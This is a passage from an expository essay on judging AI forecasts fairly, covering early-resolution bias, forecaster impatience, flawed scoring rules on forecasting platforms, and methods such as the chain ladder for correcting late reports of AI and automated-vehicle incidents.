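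Kokotajlo and colleagues should also have expected a pace below 100%. They say that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) but that their median dates were later, so they thought events would more likely than not run behind the scenario. An evaluator who treats the scenario as a median forecast will see a pace of 80% as a mistake, even though the forecasters may have judged the odds correctly.

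The November result came after Todd's article. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most bullish version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

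This is a serious miss for the August model, but the outcome is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7 and the August forecast would look much better. The result also covers only one quantity, so it can't replace the August average across many quantities. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged a related quantity, AI's boost to software research, to be behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

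### A survey scored after its deadline

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers after that date, when forecasts could prove too high as well as too low. Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
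|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

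Five of the seven medians were too low, though two of those were almost exact, and the other two were too high. The benchmark forecasts were mostly good and the revenue forecast was poor, so the results are more mixed than Todd's account suggests. About 78% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But the intervals concern only seven outcomes, and most participants did not give any. Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the 86% may be out of date.

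The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

The revenue question had a different flaw. Its "current" figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. So the old figure explains some of the error, but most of it came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a single year.

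Epoch also compared participants who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. Once all the answers were in, those who expected it later had scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The survey had few sceptics, with nine in ten participants expecting this level of AI by 2040, so it can't settle whether sceptics do worse.

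The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in four areas. OpenAI raised three of the ratings and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The median forecasts for the three had been 60%, 30% and 65%, so participants expected about 1.6 increases rather than three.

### The existential risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about the distant future. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that participants had underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology.

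The probabilities they gave to the AI outcomes that occurred were low:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question was in which year AI would win a gold medal. If AI had failed in July 2025, the question would have stayed open and presumably would not have been among the 38, so its inclusion looks like a case of early-resolution bias.

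Without the olympiad question, the average probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for domain experts. Both groups still look too cautious about AI, and the experts still did better.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to keep the olympiad question, add the other date questions, and score them all for 2025. One asked when a system would exist that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters (90% range 2035 to 2120) and 2046 for the nine domain experts (2029 to 2100). Both groups therefore gave this outcome less than a 5% chance of happening by 2025, and the question was still unresolved. On the olympiad question alone, the Brier scores are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts. Averaging in the unresolved question roughly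 halves them to 0.48 and 0.42, and the experts' score is still lower.

The olympiad result is also a noisy measure of timing. The 2025 exam had one exceptionally hard problem and five easy or medium ones. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medal was only incremental progress, because AI systems were already at about that level. With a different mix of problems, the medal might have come a year later. Scoring each group's whole forecast curve would distinguish forecasters who expected gold in 2026 from those who expected it in 2050.

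The ratio of the two groups' probabilities shows how strongly each AI result favours the experts. Experts gave the MATH outcome 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, the MMLU outcome 3.5 times and the QuALITY outcome 2.2 times. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get 17 to 1 in favour of the experts, or about 65 to 1 with the olympiad included. But scores on AI benchmarks rise together, so the three benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one would, about 2 or 3 to 1.

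Superforecasters did better than experts on the climate questions. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Each panel had its own specialists, so this doesn't prove that experts are generally too optimistic about technology, but it is a reason not to attribute their better results on AI to knowledge alone.

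Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, so predicting no change was hard to beat.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

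The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run results would help settle disagreements about risks over the rest of the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. So far the scores have not helped either. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

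If all 169 participants contributed to a correlation of zero, its 95% margin of error would be about 0.15 either way. That would rule out a strong tendency for accurate forecasters to be more worried, or less worried, than the rest. But some questions had far fewer answers. About 57 people gave a date for the advanced AI system that Hadshar describes, which would widen the margin to 0.26. For the nine domain experts alone, the margin would be 0.66, too wide to rule out a strong relationship.

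Scores based on 38 outcomes also measure skill only roughly, and luck in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. If only 40% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.15. The scores combine AI with bioweapons, renewable energy and other subjects, so they may be a poor measure of a person's judgement about AI.

A zero correlation between short-run accuracy and estimated risk can't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, because it measures only whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. Four accurate forecasters say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four inaccurate ones say 1%, 3%, 7% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero, yet the accurate forecasters are much closer to the best estimate. To detect this pattern, researchers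 would need to check whether accurate forecasters' estimates are closer together, though agreement wouldn't prove them right.

Forecasting skill can also change quickly within a single field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The review recommends tracking different types of forecaster on near-term questions, but describes extending these records to long-range questions as an open problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) similarly questions whether AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions will carry over to less familiar kinds.

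The tournament's next large group of results is due in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Because only five domain experts answered, even a "yes" would be weak evidence about experts in general.

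## Writing questions and rewards that allow fair early scoring

Early scoring can change the forecasts. If a platform pays out as soon as a question settles, a forecaster who prefers a reward now to one in five years has a reason to exaggerate the chance of anything that could happen soon. Hoga and Lehmann calculate the size of this exaggeration in their example of a best-of-three series, in which Alice leads Bob by one game to none.

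Alice's chance of winning the series is p = 0.75, and her chance of winning it early, in the second game, is q = 0.5. The forecaster receives a fixed sum minus the Brier score when the series ends, and values a reward after the second game at 1 + r times the same reward after the third. The early win therefore gets extra weight. The total weight on "yes" is p + qr, while the weight on "no" is still 1 − p. The best report is the share of the total weight that falls on "yes":

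best report = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

With r = 0.2 this is 0.85/1.1, or 77%. If the question is "Will Bob win?", it can only resolve early to "no", and the best report is 23% instead of 25%.

An exaggeration of two points is small, but longer waits lead to larger ones. If an event has a 40% chance of happening within five years, spread evenly over that period, a forecaster who values a reward about 18% less for each year of delay does best by saying 53%. One who cares only about the earliest possible reward should say 100%.

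### Evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this exaggeration in real forecasts. They sorted Metaculus's yes-or-no questions by hand and compared 775 scheduled events with 798 unscheduled events that could happen early but not be ruled out early. They studied 202 forecasters who had answered many questions of both kinds. When these forecasters gave a 25% chance, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events only 17.1% of the time. The gap was wider at higher probabilities. On the study's fitted lines, events that happen 70% of the time get an average forecast of about 70% if they are scheduled and 79% if they are not.

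The two sets of questions cover different mixes of topics. Elections account for 25% of the forecasts about scheduled events and 3% of those about unscheduled ones. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to forecasts whose type was unusual for their topic. If one in ten questions on a topic is unscheduled, forecasts on that question count ten times. They also measured the gap within each person's record before averaging, in case different people had chosen different kinds of question. The gap remained, and weighting by topic barely changed it.

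### Impatience or a tendency to overrate change

These checks do not show that impatience causes the gap. A "yes" on an unscheduled question usually means something has changed, such as a war starting or a president resigning. If people overrate the chance of change, their forecasts will be too high even if they are perfectly patient. Weighting by topic doesn't help, because questions on the same topic still differ in whether a "yes" means change. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their main comparison can't separate impatience from a cognitive bias about unscheduled events.

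Hoga and Lehmann's evidence for impatience comes from 197 reversed questions, which could end early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should make forecasts on these questions too low. They were lower than forecasts of equally likely scheduled events, although the pattern was "not as clear cut". Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse when the question does. But a tendency to overrate change would reverse, since someone who overrates the chance that a government will fall must underrate the chance that it will survive. Sports questions are a better test because Germany's elimination would not upset any status quo. Most of the 197 questions were about competitions of this kind, but the low forecasts may reflect how people forecast sport more than they reflect impatience.

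The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If every "yes" arrives before the deadline, then under the formula, impatience multiplies the odds by 1 + r. A forecast of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, but the unscheduled events happened at odds of about 1 to 4.8, so the forecasters' odds were 1.6 times too high. For scheduled events, they were 1.1 times too high. For impatience alone to explain the difference, forecasters would have to value an early reward nearly 50% more than one at the deadline, even though the median forecast covered only 118 days. Some forecasters may be that impatient for website points, but overrating change probably explains part of the gap.

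The gap was smaller in people's last forecasts on a question than in their first. For events that happen 30% of the time, the fitted gap was 3.3 percentage points in first forecasts and 1.3 in last ones. Impatience would explain this, because the wait for the result is shorter after a last forecast, but so would a tendency to overrate change, because less time is left for anything to change.

An experiment could test whether forecasts run high partly because forecasters are impatient to be paid, or only because they overrate the chance of change. Researchers would give two groups the same questions, and pay one group when each question settles and the other on the scheduled date. The first group's forecasts will be higher if impatience matters, and otherwise the two groups will agree.

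Even if the exaggeration is common, it may not apply to AI milestones. Only 3% of the forecasts about unscheduled events concerned AI, and the forecasts in the recent AI scorecards were mostly too low. Hoga and Lehmann point out that impatience can improve accuracy when it offsets an opposite error. They also warn against using their estimate to correct other forecasts, since the exaggeration depends on the forecaster and the length of the wait.

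### How exaggeration and early-resolution bias hide each other

Impatience makes forecasts of unscheduled events too high, while early-resolution bias makes them look too low. In the earlier record of 100 one-year and 100 five-year questions, 45% of the questions settled by the end of the first year had resolved "yes", although the true probability was 40%. A forecaster who gave 45% instead of 40% on every question would have looked perfectly calibrated. An evaluator would discover the overestimate only by applying the scheduled-date filter Lehmann proposed.

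Hoga and Lehmann excluded 35 questions from their study for this reason. If all 35 were unscheduled events that happened early, including them would have raised the share of unscheduled events that happened from 25.8% to 28.9%. The average forecast for unscheduled events was 37%, so including the early results would have made the overestimate look more than a quarter smaller.

### Scores that count only the days before settlement

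A faulty scoring rule can reward much larger exaggerations, even from perfectly patient forecasters. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen examined a rule used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting sites. The rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days until the question settled, so each early day counted for much more if the question settled early.

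In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and ends as "no". The forecaster says x for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score, but if it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²

An honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081. The lowest possible penalty, 0.026, comes from saying 74%.

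Under Metaculus's rule, which counts the days after settlement as zero, the first two weeks make up 2/52 of the score whatever happens, so 10% is the best forecast again. The drawback is that people who correctly predict an early event get very small scores, which often confuses new users. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of impatience, because the points still arrive sooner if the event happens. Metaculus's *New scoring system* (2016) describes an earlier change meant partly to fix how the platform treated early settlement.

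Forecasters on Good Judgment Open estimated the probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. Sempere and Lawsen think these forecasts started much too high, as the faulty rule would encourage. They doubt that people did this deliberately. Forecasters who happen to start high rise up the leaderboard, and others learn the same habit from their own scores.

But at least one forecaster had thought about timing. A CSET-Foretell user in the top 1% commented on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The user wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" was years away, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

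### Attention after dramatic events

People also judge forecasts informally, often only after a disaster. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If nobody checks forecasts until something terrible happens, forecasters have an incentive to predict disaster every time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this the forecaster's dilemma.

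They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the expected value of each outcome, with an extremist who added 2.5 to every one of the ideal forecasts:

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist performs far worse than the ideal forecaster overall, but better if the evaluator looks only at extreme outcomes. This reversal does not occur when outcomes are highly predictable, because the ideal forecaster then predicts the extreme ones.

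Waiting for more results corrects early-resolution bias, but not the bias that comes from checking forecasts only when an incident occurs. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For example, suppose an analyst gives 20 AI products a 30% chance of a serious incident within a year and 80 others a 5% chance. Six of the 20 and four of the 80 have an incident. A journalist who looks only at those ten products will find that the analyst never put the risk above 30%. Grouping by forecast shows that incidents occurred at exactly the rates the analyst predicted, 30% in the first group and 5% in the second. A rival who gave every product a 90% chance would look prescient if judged only on the ten products with incidents, but just 10% of all the products had one.

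An evaluator who cares most about disasters can still give them priority. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, with extra weight on the probabilities the forecaster gave to extreme values. In their simulation, this method again ranked the ideal forecaster first.

### When to pay forecasters

Impatience stops distorting forecasts if the reward arrives on the same date whatever happens. Paying more for late results can also work, but only if the organiser knows how impatient each forecaster is. For the forecaster who prefers early rewards by 20%, the best forecast that Alice will win depends on the payment rule:

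| Payment rule | Best report (true probability 75%) |
|---|---|
| Pay when the series ends | 77% |
| Pay after the scheduled third game, even if Alice wins in the second | 75% |
| Pay when the series ends, with 20% more for a late result | 75% |
| Pay when the series ends, with 50% more for a late result | 72% |

Paying on the scheduled date is simpler, but it weakens the reward. To someone who values rewards 18% less for each year of delay, $100 in five years is worth about $37 today, which may not be enough to motivate careful research.

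The organiser also has to keep operating until then. CSET-Foretell eventually became a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, which has since closed it. The programme and its predecessors published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The organisers may have annulled some of the others, but forecasters will never receive a score for any that were still open when the programme closed.

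Organisers can delay prize money more easily than reputation. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize money at the end, but shows a leaderboard once a single question has resolved. An organiser could hide the leaderboard until a fixed date, but couldn't stop people on social media from praising a forecaster whose prediction had just come true. Removing prizes wouldn't prevent this praise either, and would take away a reason to work hard. Most forecasts in Hoga and Lehmann's study had no money at stake, so if impatience did cause the exaggeration, forecasters were mainly impatient for reputation.

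Another option is to pay everyone immediately by scoring forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome, as Witkowski et al. propose in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. The payment date no longer depends on the event, so impatient forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. But if the stand-in is the crowd's forecast, forecasters again have an incentive to copy the crowd.

Awarding prizes only to the top few places can also reward forecasters for misstating their uncertainty. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true range of outcomes finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating the uncertainty on two questions. An early leaderboard has the same weakness because it rests on few results. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using more questions, or a lottery in which better scores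 earn more tickets. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score. According to the Metaculus FAQ, this makes honest forecasting effectively the best strategy for the top quarter of forecasters if there are enough independent questions.

### Which probabilities to ask for

A forecast curve gives the evaluator a probability to score at any cut-off, but impatient forecasters can still have a reason to misreport it. For example, if an event is certain to happen within five years and equally likely at any time, an honest curve reaches 50% after two and a half years. If the platform gives the reward when the event happens, a forecaster who values rewards 18% less for each year of delay maximizes the expected value of their reward by reporting 62% for that date.

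Hoga and Lehmann prefer to replace the open-ended question with questions about one or more fixed dates. The organiser asks whether the event will have happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on, and pays for each answer when its date arrives. Even if the event happens in 2027, the organiser doesn't pay for the 2030 forecast until 2030. The evaluator can also use the yearly answers for cut-off scoring.

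Asking for the probability that an event will happen by the end of each month, instead of each year, can distinguish a forecaster who expected it in January from one who expected it in December, but it requires twelve times as many probabilities. Extra dates also provide much less evidence than the same number of separate events would. If the event happens in 2028, the answers for 2027 to 2031 are "no" once and "yes" four times, but all five depend on when that one event happened.

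### What to publish in advance

An organiser can prevent many disputes by publishing the list of questions, the cut-off dates and the scoring rule before anyone forecasts. The rule should cover the weight of each question and how to treat overdue and annulled ones. Metaculus explains that its scores reward honest forecasts only if every day of a question has the same weight or the platform fixes the weights in advance. Otherwise the outcome can affect the weights, as it did on Good Judgment Open.

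A fixed list also stops forecasters from choosing easy questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to make it worse by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. The best possible expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. The organiser can require everyone to answer every question or, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest, enter the crowd's median for any question a forecaster skips.

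The main drawback of a fixed list of questions is that it goes out of date, which happens quickly in AI. New questions can go into a separate batch with its own start date and cut-offs. Publishing the scoring rule makes any flaw easier to exploit, so the organiser should first work out which forecast would get the best expected score in a few imaginary cases. Working through the two-week example would have revealed the fault in Good Judgment Open's rule in a few minutes.

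An organiser could publish 60 AI milestones in January 2027 and ask forecasters for the probability that an AI system will pass each one by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031. Each January from 2028 to 2032, the organiser would calculate Brier scores for the year just ended and pay out a fifth of the prize money. If an AI system passes a milestone in March 2027, the answer is "yes" for all five years, but forecasters still have to wait for each January's payment. If AI systems have passed only three milestones by the end of 2027, the organiser still scores all 60 forecasts in the first round, so a forecaster who expected slow progress can take the lead.

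## Correcting early incident counts for late reports

Nobody can list an AI system's accidents in advance, as an organiser can with forecasting questions, so an evaluator has to count incidents as reports come in. Many reports come in late. The time between an incident and its appearance in the record is the reporting delay.

Suppose an AI product causes 100 incidents every month. Users report 40% of them in the month they happen, 35% in the next month and 25% in the month after that. At the end of March, the record contains 100 incidents from January, 75 from February and 40 from March. The counts fall only because of the reporting delay, which makes the product seem to be getting much safer.

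Open forecasting questions and patients still in hospital are at least on a list, but unreported incidents are not.

### How incidents reach the record

After an incident, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the AI system and report it. The people who keep the record may then review the report before publishing it. Each step takes time, and some incidents drop out at each one.

Noticing an incident can be the longest part of the delay in reporting it. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) cites an IBM estimate that companies took an average of 204 days to identify a data breach in 2023. People notice a fatal car crash at once, but they may not know that software was helping to drive. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes in July 2026 involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, the most in any month so far. Four were fatal, and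 the public had not connected any of the four with the software.

Sometimes a chatbot's possible role in a death becomes public only through a lawsuit. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. Anyone counting chatbot-related deaths in the summer of 2024 would probably have missed the case, although his death had been on record for months.

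Serious incidents often reach the record faster than minor ones because they attract police, journalists and regulators, so the early record looks too severe. Suppose 10 serious and 90 minor incidents happen each month, and people report 80% of the serious ones but only 30% of the minor ones within the month. The newest month then shows 8 serious and 27 minor incidents, which makes the serious share 23% instead of 10%. The evaluator can fix this by dividing each group's count by its own reporting rate (8/0.8 = 10 and 27/0.3 = 90). If serious harms mostly come to light through lawsuits, which are slow, the early record will look too mild instead.

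### The chain ladder

Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has yet told them about. Their standard method is the chain ladder. The evaluator arranges the reports by the month of the incident and the time since then:

| Month of incident | Reported by the end of that month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 75 | 100 |
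| February | 40 | 75 | ? |
| March | 40 | ? | ? |

The method assumes that every month's count grows in the same proportions. Between the first and second columns, January and February together grew from 80 to 150, a factor of 1.875. Between the second and third, January grew from 75 to 100, a factor of 1.33. The estimates are therefore:

- February: 75 × 1.33 = 100
- March: 40 × 1.875 × 1.33 = 100

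This is the same as dividing March's 40 reports by the 40% that usually arrive in the first month.

The estimate for the newest month is the least certain because it depends on the fewest reports. If N incidents happened and each had a probability p of reaching the record by the data cut-off, the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(N(1 − p)/p). That is about 6 incidents for February, with p at 0.75, and about 12 for March, with p at 0.4, so the March estimate could easily be anywhere from 75 to 125. If only 5% of reports arrived in the first month, the standard deviation would be 44, and the newest month's estimate would be almost useless. The true uncertainty is larger because the formula treats the reporting pattern as known and the reports as independent.

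Averaging the delays of all the reports received so far underestimates the usual delay. In the example, the true average is 0.85 months (0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2). By the end of March, the record holds 120 reports with no delay, 70 with a delay of one month and 25 with a delay of two, which average only 0.56 months because the slow reports for February and March have not arrived yet. The chain ladder avoids this error because it calculates each factor only from months old enough to provide the data for it.

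The method can't estimate reports that arrive later than the last column, or incidents that nobody ever reports.

### Measured delays for data breaches

Reporting delays can be irregular, as they are for data breaches. Xu and colleagues used records from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit organisation, and counted only breaches that became public within a year. For January 2022, the record had 5 breaches by the end of the month and 91 by the end of December. A chain ladder based on January alone would multiply every first-month count by 18.2. February's first-month count was 10, so it would predict 182 breaches, but the final count was 77.

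The share of breaches reported in the first month rose from 5% in January to 57% in December. December's first count was 155, and dividing Xu and colleagues' cost figures by their assumed cost per breach gives a final count of 272. Applying January's factor to December's first count would have given about 2,800 breaches.

The same cost figures imply that the record at the end of 2022 contained 1,309 of that year's eventual 1,681 breaches, so more than a fifth were missing. Xu and colleagues' model estimated a total of 1,722, about 2% too high. The model allows both the number of breaches and the pattern of delays to change over time, and allows counts to vary more than simple chance would suggest.

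In their test, the model's root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 3.0. The error was 26.1 for the ordinary chain ladder and 7.2 for a version by the actuary Thomas Mack. Mack's version adds a measure of uncertainty but normally gives the same central estimates as the ordinary one, so the gap between the two probably reflects how the researchers set them up. The test also covered only one year, so it is weak evidence about how well the model would work on AI incidents.

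### When the speed of reporting changes

The chain ladder overestimates incidents if people start to report faster. Suppose a product has 100 incidents every month, and users usually report 40% of them immediately. In March, a newspaper story about the product leads users to report 60% immediately. The record shows 60 incidents for March, and the old factors scale these up to 150. The evaluator would see a 50% rise in incidents, although only the speed of reporting had changed.

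We can't tell from the March figures alone whether reporting got faster or incidents really rose to 150, but April's reports can help. If 150 incidents happened in March and people reported them at the old speed, about 52 more reports will arrive in April. If only 100 happened, at most 40 remain to be reported. Publicity can also prompt people to report incidents they would never have mentioned before. The higher count is then real, but it can't be compared fairly with counts from earlier months.

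Clearing a backlog causes a different error. Suppose a company finds 50 forgotten incidents from January and reports them in March. January's total rises from 100 to 150, which raises the last factor from 1.33 to 2. The estimates for February and March also rise to 150, because the method treats the backlog as part of the normal pattern. The evaluator should add the 50 incidents to January but leave them out when calculating the factors. If the fault that caused the backlog also affected February and March, those months need a separate correction.

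A new reporting rule usually requires a new table, because the old factors describe reporting under the old rule. Epidemiologists had this problem when the official definition of AIDS changed. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay via an EM algorithm* (2019) cites a model for that case, which allows the pattern of delays to switch at a change point.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists call estimating recent cases from incomplete reports "nowcasting". *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the available data as a triangle, like the filled part of the table above, and the task as completing the square. The chain ladder is one way to do this. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) explains that the chain ladder is equivalent to a statistical model with one term for when the events happened and another for how long the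 reports were delayed. Researchers can add terms to this model for places, seasons or other influences on reporting.

The mpox researchers also let the delays change over time. They set a maximum delay, which helps the model follow recent reporting habits and run faster. The maximum has to be long enough to include nearly all reports. A few weeks may be enough for an infectious disease, but would exclude most harms that become known through lawsuits.

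A nowcast can also use information about how many incidents to expect. Insurers have a simple version, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds the reports received so far to the number that should still be missing:

estimate = reports so far + expected incidents × (1 − p)

In the month of the newspaper story, the evaluator has 60 reports and expects 100 incidents, of which 60% would normally still be unreported. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is 60 + 100 × 0.6 = 120, closer to the true 100 than the chain ladder's 150. The method is especially useful for small counts. If the newest month has no reports at all, the chain ladder gives zero, because it multiplies the number of reports received so far. If the evaluator expects five incidents a month, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is 5 × 0.6 = 3.

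However, a poor expectation can hide a real change. If 150 incidents actually happened in March, the estimate of 120 is much too low. For a fast-growing AI product, the expected number should rise with exposure. Otherwise, the evaluator is assuming that ten times as many users will have the same number of incidents.

### US crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, keeps the most detailed public record of this kind in the United States. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under some or all conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

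NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued in April, took effect on 16 June and runs until April 2028. Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems by the 15th of the following month, but they don't have to report less serious Level 2 crashes.

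These deadlines make the reporting delay depend on a crash's severity. If a company learns on 1 July of a fatal crash and a crash that caused only property damage, its report on the first is due by 6 July and its report on the second by 15 August. If companies always waited for the deadline, a record closed on 31 July would contain most of July's serious crashes and none of the minor ones.

The 2025 amendment also changed which reports companies must file. Earlier versions of the order required companies to report many crashes within one or five days. The new version exempts some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, mainly those in which another road user hit the automated vehicle. Usually only one company now has to report each crash, which reduces duplicates. An evaluator who compares counts from before and after June 2025 could mistake any of these changes for a change in safety.

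Companies also have to update a five-day report if they learn something materially new, such as a more serious injury. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a car may report an air bag deployment almost immediately, while the company learns about injuries later. The company doesn't have to look for further details. The number of known injuries can therefore keep rising after the number of crashes has stopped changing, so the injury count needs its own correction.

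The published files give the month of each crash and the month of the first report, which is enough to build a chain-ladder table. They also contain an identifier that helps evaluators count a crash only once when it has several reports. They do not include mileage, so calculating a crash rate such as Waymo's requires mileage figures from another source.

Every deadline in the order starts when the company receives notice of the crash. For privately owned cars that record little data, the company may not receive notice until the owner complains, if at all. NHTSA warns that a company with better data connections may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

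In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports described crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch, and said that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports with potentially concerning delays. In it, NHTSA asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash, and whether customer complaints had revealed other crashes that the company never reported.

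Delay can't explain the high count for July 2026, since late reports can only add to it. But if Tesla's repairs now let it detect crashes it would once have missed, they could account for part of the rise since earlier years. More driving with the software could also account for some of it.

### AI incident databases

For most other AI systems, public records depend heavily on the news. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review reports before publishing them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, and points out that submitters have no formal incentive to report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also collects news reports in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what people have reported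 publicly or volunteered.

The AI Incident Database could support a correction for late reports. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it records the dates of each incident, each news report and each submission to the database. An evaluator can use these dates to measure separately how long incidents take to reach the news and how long news reports take to reach the database. But a harm that builds up over months has no clear starting date, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for dating it.

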